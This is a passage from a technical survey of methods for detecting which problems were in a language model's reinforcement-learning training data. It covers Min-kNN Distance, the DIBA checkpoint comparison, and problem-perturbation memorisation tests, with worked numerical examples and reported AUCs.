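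RLVR is even less likely to produce a single memorised text, because it rewards any answer that passes the checker. Suppose a model starts 40% of its answers with "We", 30% with "Let" and 30% with "Since". The answers starting with "We" continue in many different ways. Those starting with "Let" are nearly identical, and so are those starting with "Since". Greedy decoding picks "We", so the 60% of answers that start with "Let" or "Since" are all far from the greedy answer, and the peakedness may be zero.

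CDD has done badly on models trained with reinforcement learning. Gwak and colleagues tried it on three released models and got AUCs of 0.38, 0.64 and 0.50. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified no members.

### How answers converge during RLVR

To find a better signal, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) followed Qwen2.5-7B through 200 steps of GRPO and, separately, of DAPO. Each run made about six passes through the training data, with 16 answers per problem on each pass. At several checkpoints they sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems and measured three kinds of variety:

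- Lexical variety is the number of different word sequences in the answers, corrected for length.
- Logical variety depends on how often one answer implies or contradicts another, as judged by a language model.
- Semantic variety is one minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

All three fell steadily under both algorithms, even though DAPO's higher clipping limit is meant to encourage exploration. Lexical variety also fell when the researchers pooled the answers to all 300 problems, so the model was reusing phrases across problems as well as within them.

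Zhang and colleagues then looked for the text that the answers shared. They collected every three-word fragment that appeared in at least half of the answers to a problem, and had GPT-4o sort the fragments into types. Some restated the problem, some were stock phrases such as "To solve this problem", and others were symbolic steps such as equations and function definitions. The symbolic steps increased fastest. They increased on unseen problems too, but by less:

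| Training step | Repeated symbolic fragments, seen problems | Repeated symbolic fragments, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |

Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose by 3,817 on problems in the training data and by 2,636, about 70% as much, on problems outside it. A probe has to detect the difference between these two increases. These are raw counts, so longer answers could account for some of the increase in both groups.

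Zhang and colleagues grouped the answers by the symbolic fragments they shared. Most training problems had between two and four clusters, so the answers did not converge on a single solution.

| Number of clusters | Seen problems | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 44.9% | 22.4% |
| At most 4 | 67.3% | 55.1% |
| At most 8 | 95.9% | 89.8% |
| At most 16 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages match 49 problems in each group, so the first row compares 22 problems with 11. The difference of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 41. An auditor who used only these four size bands to guess which problems were seen would get an AUC of about 0.62.

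Other experiments confirm that convergence spreads beyond the training problems. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with many valid solutions and a checker that identifies which solution the model found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of task with three reinforcement learning methods, then tested it on held-out problems. The variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after one form of training.

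*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that answers also become less varied on questions the model has not solved. Under GRPO, when every answer in a group is wrong, each has zero advantage, so the loss of variety on these questions presumably comes from training on other questions.

Overtraining is a plausible reason why answers to seen problems converge more. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that once a model can solve a problem, further updates on it add little to what the model can solve but still concentrate probability on the solutions it already favours. These updates act directly on training problems and only indirectly on others.

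### Min-kNN Distance

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Min-kNN Distance, searches the sample for answers that closely match at least one other. Each answer has one nearest neighbour, and k is the number of answers that count towards the score, not the number of neighbours as in the usual "k nearest neighbours" (kNN).

1. Sample m = 32 answers to the problem, each at most 1,024 tokens long.
2. For every pair of answers, count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer answer. This is the normalised edit distance, $D_{ij}$. It is 0 for identical answers and at most 1.
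3. For each answer, find the distance to its nearest neighbour, $\text{NN}_i = \min_{j \neq i} D_{ij}$.
4. Sort these 32 values from smallest to largest and average the first k = 10.

In symbols, with $\text{NN}_{(t)}$ as the t-th smallest value, the score for a problem x is

$$\text{Min-}k\text{NN}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \text{NN}_{(t)}(x).$$

A lower score is stronger evidence that the problem was in the reinforcement learning data.

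For example, inserting one word turns "24 has eight divisors" into "24 has exactly eight divisors". The longer sentence has five words, so the edit distance between them is 1/5 = 0.2.

Now take five answers to one problem. Answers 1 and 2 are nearly the same, answers 3 and 4 are nearly the same, and answer 5 is unlike the rest:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
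| 2 | 0.10 | – | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | – | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.14 | – | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | – |

The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.10, 0.10, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.70. With k = 2, the score is (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10. The average over all ten pairs is (0.10 + 0.14 + 8 × 0.70)/10 = 0.58.

Suppose that every pair of answers to a second problem is 0.55 apart, so the Min-kNN score and the overall average are both 0.55. The second problem's answers are more similar by the overall average (0.55 against 0.58), although no two of them are close, but the first problem's answers are much more similar by Min-kNN (0.10 against 0.55).

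The overall average does not reveal the two clusters because most pairs contain answers from different clusters. In a sample of 32 answers split evenly into four clusters, this is true of 384 of the 496 pairs, or 77%. Min-kNN uses only each answer's closest match, so the number of clusters hardly affects the score when the clusters are tight and of this size.

With k = 2, both values in the example come from the same pair, because answers 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbour, so one accidental near-copy could determine the score. With k = 4, the score would cover both clusters and be 0.12. With k = 10, the setting Zhang and colleagues use, the score is very low only if ten answers have close matches.

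The score hardly depends on the other 22 answers, however. If ten answers were close to one another, it would be low even if the other 22 all used different methods. A low score therefore indicates that the model repeats itself, which may be evidence of exposure. It is only weak evidence of rigidity, because the model may still have other ways to solve the problem.

### Results on eight models

Zhang and colleagues tested Min-kNN on four released reasoning models, with 300 members and 300 non-members for each. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct on the logic puzzles from RL-MIA, with 50 members and 50 non-members per test. The intervals below come from Hanley and McNeil's formula:

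| Model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.75 | 0.71–0.79 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 0.76 | 0.72–0.80 |
| DeepSeek, Knights and Knaves | 0.80 | 0.71–0.89 |
| Qwen, Knights and Knaves | 0.68 | 0.58–0.78 |
| DeepSeek, SAT | 0.68 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Qwen, SAT | 0.57 | 0.46–0.68 |

The average is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for perplexity, the best baseline. The released models range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their training algorithms include PPO, GRPO and DAPO. The signal therefore does not depend on one model size or training method.

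The puzzle results are the cleaner test, because the members and non-members for the released models come from different sources. Three of the four intervals for the puzzles lie entirely above 0.5. The interval for Qwen on SAT includes 0.5, so that result is compatible with guessing. DeepSeek on Knights and Knaves had the highest AUC in the table, after only 24 attempts at each member puzzle during training.

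The best AUC on a released model was 0.76. On the same assumptions as for Self-Critique, that would mean catching about 26% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, so the method would identify few individual problems reliably.

### Paraphrases, distilled models and code

A developer might train on reworded versions of benchmark problems. To test whether the signal survives rewording, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase 300 of the problems that DAPO-Qwen-32B had trained on. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the signal does not depend on the exact wording of the question. But a paraphrase also keeps the difficulty and subject of a problem the same, so the signal could come from those rather than from exposure.

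Min-kNN also works on a model that had no reinforcement learning on the problems. Developers often train a smaller model by distillation, which means SFT on answers that a stronger reasoning model wrote. On OpenR1-Distill-7B, Min-kNN separated the 300 distillation problems from 300 others with an AUC of 0.76. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distilled model partly inherits the convergence of its teacher. SFT could also produce this result by itself, because it trains the model to reproduce particular answers. A low score therefore cannot show which stage of training included the problem.

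Programming gives a weaker signal than mathematics. On a 1.5-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained on both, the AUC was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.69 for code, with 100 members and 100 non-members in each test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater freedom in writing code. Edit distance may also contribute, since it counts different variable names as differences even when two programs use the same algorithm.

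They also repeated Tao and colleagues' GSM8K experiment. Like Self-Critique, Min-kNN did better on the problems with the weakest signs of exposure in pre-training. Again, those problems may also differ in difficulty, which could explain the result instead.

### Settings and cost

Detection improves with more samples until the gains level off. It also improves quickly as k rises from very small values, then changes little.

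Higher sampling temperatures also help Min-kNN, whereas randomness weakens Self-Critique. Min-kNN needs some randomness to show which problems still have varied answers. At a temperature of 0.2, a 70–30 probability split between two tokens becomes about 99–1, so even a problem with several likely solutions may get nearly identical answers.

On Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, Min-kNN took 6.65 seconds per problem with 32 samples and 4.56 seconds with 16. Self-Critique took 2.22 seconds and perplexity 1.43. Min-kNN with 32 samples would take about 55 minutes to run on the 500 problems of MATH-500 using the same server, which has eight data-centre GPUs.

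Limiting each answer to 1,024 tokens reduces the computation needed, and Zhang and colleagues found this length sufficient for detection. However, many reasoning models write much longer answers, so the probe may compare only their openings. These often restate the problem, and a long restatement would make answers look alike whether or not the model had trained on the problem.

### Similar text and similar methods

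Edit distance measures wording, which is an unreliable guide to the method a solution uses. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. They compared these judgements with two standard measures of textual difference, one based on shared word pairs and one on embeddings.

Both measures made errors in both directions. Correct solutions to the same problem shared a median of 61.2% of their words because they restated the same conditions and used the same set-up. This overlap could hide a difference in method. Light rewording, however, made solutions with the same approach look less alike than solutions with different approaches. Edit distance can probably make both errors too, since it also counts changes in the text.

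Lee and colleagues therefore used a language model to group solutions by approach, after checking that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They counted the approaches in 16 correct solutions per problem. GRPO lowered the average number of approaches from 2.30 to 1.79 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 1.96 to 1.76 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the solutions converged in approach as well as wording.

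Textual variety can also rise while the variety of approaches falls. When Lee and colleagues trained the 3B model with an added reward for varied text, the average number of approaches fell further than under plain GRPO, to 1.52. Most of the gain in textual variety came from writing the same approach in more ways. A model trained like this might get a high Min-kNN score, suggesting no exposure, even though its range of methods had narrowed.

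### Easy problems also get similar answers

The most serious difficulty for Min-kNN is that a model's answers to routine problems are alike even when it has not seen those problems in training. If a problem takes two lines of standard algebra, there are few ways to write the solution, so a competent model will produce similar answers each time.

In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each of the hardest problems in MATH-500 from a model they had trained only with SFT, and scored how much the wording varied. The score was about 35 on problems the model solved 2 to 12 times and about 15 on problems it solved 13 to 16 times. A second measure, which compares summaries of the steps, differed much less between the two groups (15.2 against 13.3). Much of the extra similarity on the easier problems was therefore in the wording, which is what edit distance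 measures.

*Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) sampled several models' answers to 7,500 MATH problems, 40 per problem, and found that harder problems drew a larger number of different final answers. Wrong answers were also more varied than right ones. So if reinforcement learning makes a model more accurate on its training problems, its answers to them may become more alike partly because it makes fewer mistakes.

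How alike a model's answers are depends on more than their length. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 15 tasks across 13 models, using embeddings to measure variety. Answers to GSM8K averaged 137 words and had a variety of 0.128. Answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, averaged 142 words but had about twice the variety, at 0.262. Algebra answers were longer than those to GSM8K but had even less variety, at 0.110. The kind of task matters more than the number of words, so an auditor who matches members and non-members only on answer length may still be measuring differences between tasks.

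Some models also repeat themselves on almost every question. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, 128 graph-colouring puzzles with several valid solutions and sampled eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model found an average of only 1.16 different colourings per puzzle. A fixed cut-off taken from a model with more varied answers could wrongly flag most of these puzzles as training data.

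As with Self-Critique, an auditor can reduce these errors by comparing suspect problems with similar new ones that the model solves equally often. Comparing only correct answers would also remove the variety that comes from mistakes. Neither step accounts for problems whose answers were already alike before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues report no Min-kNN scores for their models before RLVR, so it is unclear how much of the difference between members and non-members RLVR created.

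## Comparing the model with its checkpoint before reinforcement learning

Self-Critique and Min-kNN Distance examine only the finished model, so they cannot distinguish habits that RLVR created from habits the model already had. An auditor who also has the pre-RL checkpoint (the model's weights before reinforcement learning) can measure what changed on each problem. Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), which Liu and colleagues introduced in November 2025 and revised in 2026, measures how much the two versions differ in how often they solve a problem and in their token probabilities.

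### What the earlier checkpoint adds

Suppose a model solves problem A in 2 of 8 attempts before RLVR and 7 of 8 after, and solves problem B in 7 of 8 attempts both before and after. The success rates after RLVR are the same, but only A's rose, so A is more likely to have been in the RLVR training data.

Auditors already make this comparison for ordinary fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the checkpoint from before fine-tuning as a baseline, because the differences in token probabilities directly measure what the training changed. The same idea helps little with the usual scores on RLVR models. Liu and colleagues subtracted the earlier checkpoint's value from the later one's for four of these scores (loss, Min-K%, entropy and a score based on text compression), and the AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.60. DIBA also compares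 how well the two models solve the problem.

### Two signals from the GRPO gradient

In the GRPO gradient, the weight on each token is

$$m = \hat{A} + \beta\,(r - 1), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta},$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage and r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. Liu and colleagues derive one signal from each term.

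The advantage is higher for correct answers, so the model's success rate on a training problem should rise over many passes. DIBA therefore measures the success rate before and after RLVR.

The second term comes from the KL penalty, which for one token is

$$K = r - \log r - 1.$$

K is zero when both models give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Its gradient is $(1 - r)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and subtracting β times this from the objective's gradient produces the second term of m. DIBA reuses K to measure drift, meaning how far the token probabilities have moved. The advantages cause this drift, and the KL penalty opposes it. K can also measure drift in models trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

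Drift and improvement also occur on problems outside the training data, because all problems share the same parameters. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Alignment*, separate the two effects for on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and learns to match a larger model's token probabilities on them. To a first approximation, the progress that one training step makes on a problem x is proportional to

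$$\mathbf{1}[x \in S]\,\lVert g_x \rVert^2 + \sum_{x' \in S,\; x' \neq x} \langle g_x, g_{x'} \rangle.$$

S is the training set and $g_x$ is the gradient for problem x. The squared term is the problem's own contribution, which is never negative and is present only for members of S. The sum is the contribution from all the other training problems, which can be positive or negative. A detector works when a member's own contribution stands out from that of the other problems.

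The same algebra applies to a simple policy-gradient step in RLVR if $g_x$ is the gradient of the success rate on x. When the model always solves x, the success rate cannot rise further, so $g_x$ is zero and both terms vanish.

### Computing the score

1. Sample N = 8 answers to the problem from each of the two models.
2. Run the checker on all 16. The share of right answers from each model gives the base score and the fine-tuned score.
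3. Take the eight answers from the RL-trained model and compute the probability of every token under both models. Average K over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers:

$$D(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \big(r_{i,t} - \log r_{i,t} - 1\big).$$

4. On the same answers, compute the confidence shift, which is how much more probable each whole answer has become:

$$C(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ft}}(o_i \mid q) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)\big].$$

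5. Compute the confidence shift again, but divide each answer's difference by the answer's size after file compression. This adjusts for how much distinct text the answer contains.
6. Give the five numbers to a small classifier. A random forest (100 decision trees that vote) and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) each make a prediction, and a final logistic regression combines them into one membership score.

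Take problem A, with 2 of 8 right before RLVR and 7 of 8 after. The base score is 0.25 and the fine-tuned score is 0.875. Suppose one of the later answers has only four tokens:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | r | K | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.001 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.636 | +1.39 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.027 | −0.22 |
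| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The average of K is 0.17, and the confidence shift is the sum of the last column, 1.22. If the answer compresses to 20 bytes, the adjusted shift is 0.06. If the other seven answers gave the same values, the classifier would receive 0.25, 0.875, 0.17, 1.22 and 0.06.

Nearly all of the divergence comes from token 2. Divergence in real answers is similarly uneven. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that RLVR leaves the next-token distribution almost unchanged at most positions, often more than 80% and in some cases more than 98%. The average divergence over a long answer can therefore be small even if the model now makes a different choice at an important step.

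K is a standard estimator of the KL divergence. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) point out in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* that it is unbiased when the tokens come from the trained model's distribution. Suppose token 2 had a single alternative, with probability 0.8 before training and 0.2 after. K for that alternative is 1.614, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.636 + 0.2 × 1.614 = 0.832, which equals the KL divergence. But DIBA samples at a temperature of 0.5 and keeps only the most likely tokens, up to 90% of the probability. The alternative would then never appear, and the estimate would be 0.636. The score can still rank problems, but it does not measure the divergence accurately.

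The success rates are also noisy. If both models solve a problem half the time and each attempts it eight times, the later model will still get at least five more right answers about 1% of the time. An auditor who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand therefore needs more evidence than a rise from 2 right answers to 7.

### Results on Qwen2.5

Liu and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO and with DAPO. Each run made 60 passes through the training problems, with 16 answers per problem on each pass. Members and non-members both came from the test split of MATH. The classifier learned from some of these problems and predicted membership for the rest.

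| Measure | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, loss on the published solution | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| AUC, best entropy score | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUC, DIBA | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, best of 13 baselines | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, DIBA | 7.3% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 10.7% |

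The entropy row shows the best result from three versions, whose AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.65. One version scored the model's own sampled answers, so the older methods had access to the text that RLVR had reinforced.

The test covered about 508 problems. If half were members, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.76 for the lowest DIBA result, which is above every baseline's AUC. The true positive rates are less certain, because about 254 non-members are too few to measure a 0.1% false positive rate. The reported rates are in effect the share of members that scored above every non-member. Zero false positives among 254 non-members is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 1.2%.

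Models trained with DAPO were easier to audit than those trained with GRPO at both sizes. Liu and colleagues suggest that DAPO moves the model further from its starting point. *Sparse but Critical* supports this with its finding that DAPO's higher clipping limit spreads changes over more tokens.

The fine-tuned score has the highest AUC of any single feature, but with GRPO on the 7B model it identified almost no members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. It can take only nine values because it counts successes over eight attempts. Many non-members also get 8 out of 8, so no cut-off can separate them from members with the same score. The divergence D(q) was the best single feature at that false-positive rate.

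The features' relative importance looks different when they are removed in turn. The true positive rate was 15.4% with all five features, 11.4% without the three drift features (D(q) and both confidence shifts), and zero when the base score, the earlier checkpoint's success rate, was also removed. Most of the true positive rate therefore depended on the base score, and the drift features added 4 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence that the pre-RL checkpoint helps, though it appears to come from only one of the four models.

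The direction of the drift signal also varied between models. In three of the four, the members that DIBA identified most confidently had drifted more than most non-members, but in the 3B model trained with DAPO they had drifted less. An auditor therefore cannot assume that more drift means membership.

### Which problems leave a trace

Liu and colleagues sorted the test problems by the two success rates. Already-mastered problems are those that both models solved in every sampled attempt, and never-learned problems are those that neither model solved at all. All others count as actively learned. A separate classifier for each group gave these AUCs:

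| Group | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.551 | 0.518 | 0.525 | 0.485 |
| Never learned | 0.687 | 0.559 | 0.661 | 0.528 |
| Actively learned | 0.765 | 0.912 | 0.877 | 0.937 |

Detection is close to guessing on problems the model has already mastered, because all the answers in a group earn the same reward and so have zero advantage. Under GRPO, such a group still produces a small update because the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its reference copy. Zhao and colleagues confirmed in a test of their own training code that the gradient is not zero. DAPO discards these groups, so they have no effect on the model.

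The group definitions also contribute to the result. The base and fine-tuned success rates are both 1 for every already-mastered problem and both 0 for every never-learned problem, so they cannot separate members from non-members in either group. That leaves the classifier with only the drift features. Under GRPO, those features alone reached 0.66 and 0.69 on never-learned problems, so drift can reveal exposure even when the model has not visibly improved.

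Some problems that the model never learned probably produced large updates. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it would get about ten right answers in the 960 attempts of a full GRPO run, and a lone right answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87. In an audit with eight attempts at that problem, all eight would be wrong 92% of the time.

The already-mastered group included 191 of the 508 problems for the 7B model trained with GRPO. A stronger model might solve nearly all of an older benchmark before RLVR begins, and DIBA could then find almost nothing, whatever the training data contained.

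### When training on one problem improves others

DIBA's AUC was near chance early in training and rose as the model came to solve training problems more often than held-out ones. Such a gap is common. *RLoop* (2025) reports that training reward and validation performance diverge in standard RLVR, and that models lose the ability to solve some problems while learning to solve others.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on two other sets of problems. One came from the original MATH training split and the other contained reworded, more complex versions of MATH problems. For the 7B model with GRPO, the success rates were:

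| Problem set | Members, before and after | Non-members, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original MATH training problems | 0.469 → 0.893 | 0.437 → 0.565 |
| Reworded problems | 0.482 → 0.754 | 0.487 → 0.621 |

Detection was almost perfect on the original problems and much worse on the reworded ones. The proposed explanation is that improvement on the original problems carried over less to non-members. This is plausible, but members and non-members of the original set were not well matched. Before training, the 3B model used for GRPO already solved 52% of the members and 41% of the non-members, so part of the near-perfect result may reflect differences that existed before RLVR.

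On the original problems, members gained 42 percentage points and non-members 13. A generally better method would help both groups, so the extra gain suggests that the model learned something specific to the training problems, which could be a stored answer, a stored solution or a technique that suits them. The success rates and the drift don't show which.

Yang and colleagues found a similar limit in on-policy distillation. Detection was strong on tasks where training on one prompt did little for the others, and close to chance where it helped them a lot. Adding the size of the drift to two likelihood features improved detection only a little, raising the AUC from 0.727 to 0.772 for a Qwen model, from 0.801 to 0.803 for an InternLM model and from 0.729 to 0.742 for a Gemma model. Adding a measure of whether the model had moved towards its teacher raised the AUCs further, to 0.879, 0.905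 and 0.803. RLVR has no teacher model, but the change in success rate in DIBA serves a similar purpose, because it measures whether the model moved towards what training rewarded.

Spillover also explains DIBA's false positives. These are mostly easy problems that the earlier checkpoint usually solved and the trained model solves even more reliably. Their success rates resemble those of members, but their drift is moderate or weak.

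### How much training the signal needs

The main experiments used 60 passes, far more exposure than in other studies. A member problem could receive up to 960 training attempts, compared with 16 for each AIME problem in Tao and colleagues' benchmark. Dai and colleagues stopped after two passes and found an accuracy gap of only about 8 percentage points between members and non-members. They did not test DIBA, but a gap of that size would be hard to detect on a single problem with eight attempts.

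On other tasks, DIBA can detect members after only two passes of GRPO. On a tool-use dataset, where the model must call the right function with the right arguments, it had an AUC of about 0.70 and caught about 23% of members at the 0.1% false-positive rate. On an instruction-following dataset, the AUC was about 0.71. Those runs used batches of 32 problems instead of 512, so each pass could contain 16 times as many updates.

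### What an auditor needs

DIBA requires an automatic checker, the released model's token probabilities and its pre-RL checkpoint. Liu and colleagues argue that the checkpoint is often available for open models, because some licences require developers to name the base model and fingerprinting methods can identify it in other cases. However, if the developer ran SFT on the public base model before RLVR, comparing the released model with that base model would mix the effects of both stages, and SFT on the same problems could raise the success rate by itself.

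An auditor without access to a model's token probabilities can estimate them with substitute models. The estimates gave results well above guessing when the substitutes were trained with DAPO, but when they were trained with GRPO, the true positive rate was below 1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The classifier also needs labelled examples. In the main experiments these came from the same training run, so an outside auditor would already have to know some of the training problems. The auditor could instead train a shadow model, which is a similar model trained on problems the auditor chooses, and fit the classifier to that. A classifier fitted to the reworded problems, where the signal is weak, transferred fairly well to the original ones. One fitted to the original problems did much worse on the reworded ones, because it had been fitted to large differences in success rate. This evidence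 is limited, since the transfer experiment used only one shadow model.

Classifiers transferred reasonably well between the 3B and 7B models when the training algorithm stayed the same. They transferred much worse between GRPO and DAPO, especially at low false positive rates. An auditor who does not know which algorithm the developer used therefore cannot rely on the accuracy from the main experiments. Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, one of which accepted images. For that model, the AUC on geometry problems with diagrams was 0.73 after GRPO and 0.69 after DAPO.

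## Changing the problem to see whether a memorised solution breaks

DIBA can detect that a model improved more on its training problems than on others, but not whether the model memorised the answers or learned a better method. Changing the problem, as in the example with 2^24, tests this more directly, because a recalled solution should fail when a small change alters the right answer.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) adds a prediction for changes that keep the meaning. A model that reasons should still answer a paraphrased question correctly, while one that relies on memory may fail. Failure on either kind of change does not by itself show memorisation, because a changed problem may be harder, and unfamiliar wording can confuse a model that has memorised nothing.

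Different changes to a problem test for different kinds of memorisation. In one problem from MATH, ten people sit around a table, an organiser picks three of them at random, and the solver must find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and 10 of those give consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
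| Presentation only | The same text with its words in reverse order | 1/12 |
| New numbers, same method | Eleven people instead of ten | 1/15 |
| Old method no longer enough | The three speak in a set order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third | 1/36 |
| Missing text | Only the first 60% of the problem | Impossible to work out |

A model that has stored only the answer 1/12 fails when there are eleven people. If it has instead stored the method of dividing the number of consecutive groups by the number of all groups, it gets 1/15 for eleven people but still gives 1/12 when the original problem is changed so that the speaking order matters. The right answer is then 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36, because only a third of the consecutive groups have the second speaker in the middle.

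### A memorisation score for logic puzzles

In October 2024, Xie and colleagues turned this idea into a score using Knights and Knaves puzzles. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave and I am a knave", and Bob says "I am a knight". Ann must be a knave, because a knight would not claim to be a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob is a knight. If Ann instead says "Bob is a knight and I am a knave", the same reasoning makes Bob a knave.

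Their program makes such changes automatically. It replaces a whole statement or one part of it, and checks that the new puzzle has a different solution. It can also change only the language, for instance by using unusual names or reordering the statements. The memorisation score for a set of puzzles is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{consistently correct}}{\text{total}}.$$

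Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after the change, Acc is 0.9, CR is 0.44 and the score is 0.50. A low score is ambiguous, because a model scores zero if it solves nothing or if it still solves all of its solved puzzles after the change.

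An unreliable model can get a fairly high memorisation score without memorising anything. If it has a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, original or changed, and each puzzle is changed once, its expected score is the chance of solving the original and failing the changed version, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It is therefore more useful to compare scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini by SFT, typically on 1,000 puzzles at a time, and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles than on new ones.

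The memorisation score reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. It was higher for harder puzzles, and changes to the logic raised it more than changes to the language did. The highest scores, about 0.8 for Llama3-8B, came from swapping the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept assuming knights are honest. That is a failure to follow a stated condition, so the score probably overstates memorisation here.

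Memorisation and skill grew together during training. The memorisation score rose, but the share of solved training puzzles that failed after a change fell. Both can happen if the model solves many more puzzles:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles solved, of 1,000 | 200 | 900 |
| Of those, solved after the change | 50 | 450 |
| Memorisation score | 0.15 | 0.45 |
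| Share of solved puzzles that fail after the change | 75% | 50% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but other results also point to real learning. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally raised accuracy on puzzles with a different number. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, it solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so the model could not have succeeded by having already seen the test puzzles.

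These results may not carry over to RLVR, because the models trained on fixed answers.

### New numbers, same method

Changing the numbers is the most common version of the test. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) replaced the constants in contest problems with variables. One problem is to find the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, which is 8. Replacing each 1 with *a* makes the area 8*a*², so *a* = 2 gives 32. Each problem has up to five versions.

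They score the results in two ways. The loose score is the average accuracy over all versions. The strict score, which they recommend, counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. The scores below are percentages on problems from AMC23, the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions:

| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RL | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
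| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before RL | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

For the six 7B models in the study, the average relative drop was 47.9% by the strict score and about 15% by the loose one. Much of the strict drop comes from the scoring rule, which requires a model to get all five versions right. A model that solves every version 90% of the time, including the original, gets all five right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. It would be fairer to ask the original question five times and require five right answers.

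Yao and colleagues conclude that some RL methods rely on patterns tied to particular numbers. The loose scores give weaker support for this. Skywork's drop of 1.9 points is well within the 5.4-point standard deviation of its original score. The two models without RL also had larger relative drops than the RL-trained models of the same size, so RL probably did not create the problem.

The strict drop for the 7B models was largest, at 72.9%, on AIME 2025, the newest of the three contests that Yao and colleagues used. If memorised answers were the main cause, the older contests should show larger drops. Low reliability on hard problems fits this pattern better, because a less reliable model's score falls more when it must get several answers right in a row.

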